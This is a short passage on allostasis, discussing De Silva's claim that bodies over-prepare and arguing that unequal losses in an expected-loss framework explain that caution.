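The body also prepares for needs before they arise, a principle called *allostasis*. De Silva's example is that cells produce more energy before muscular effort. This is anticipation in the sense that the response comes before the need, but evolution may have built it in, so it doesn't show that the animal learned a pattern from its own past. De Silva adds that bodies tend to prepare too much, because being unprepared can be fatal, and suggests that a theory based on expected loss doesn't account for this caution. Unequal losses may explain much of the caution, however. If preparing carries a loss of 1 and being caught unprepared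 a loss of 100, an agent that minimises expected loss will prepare whenever the chance of need is above 1%, and most of its preparations will turn out unnecessary.
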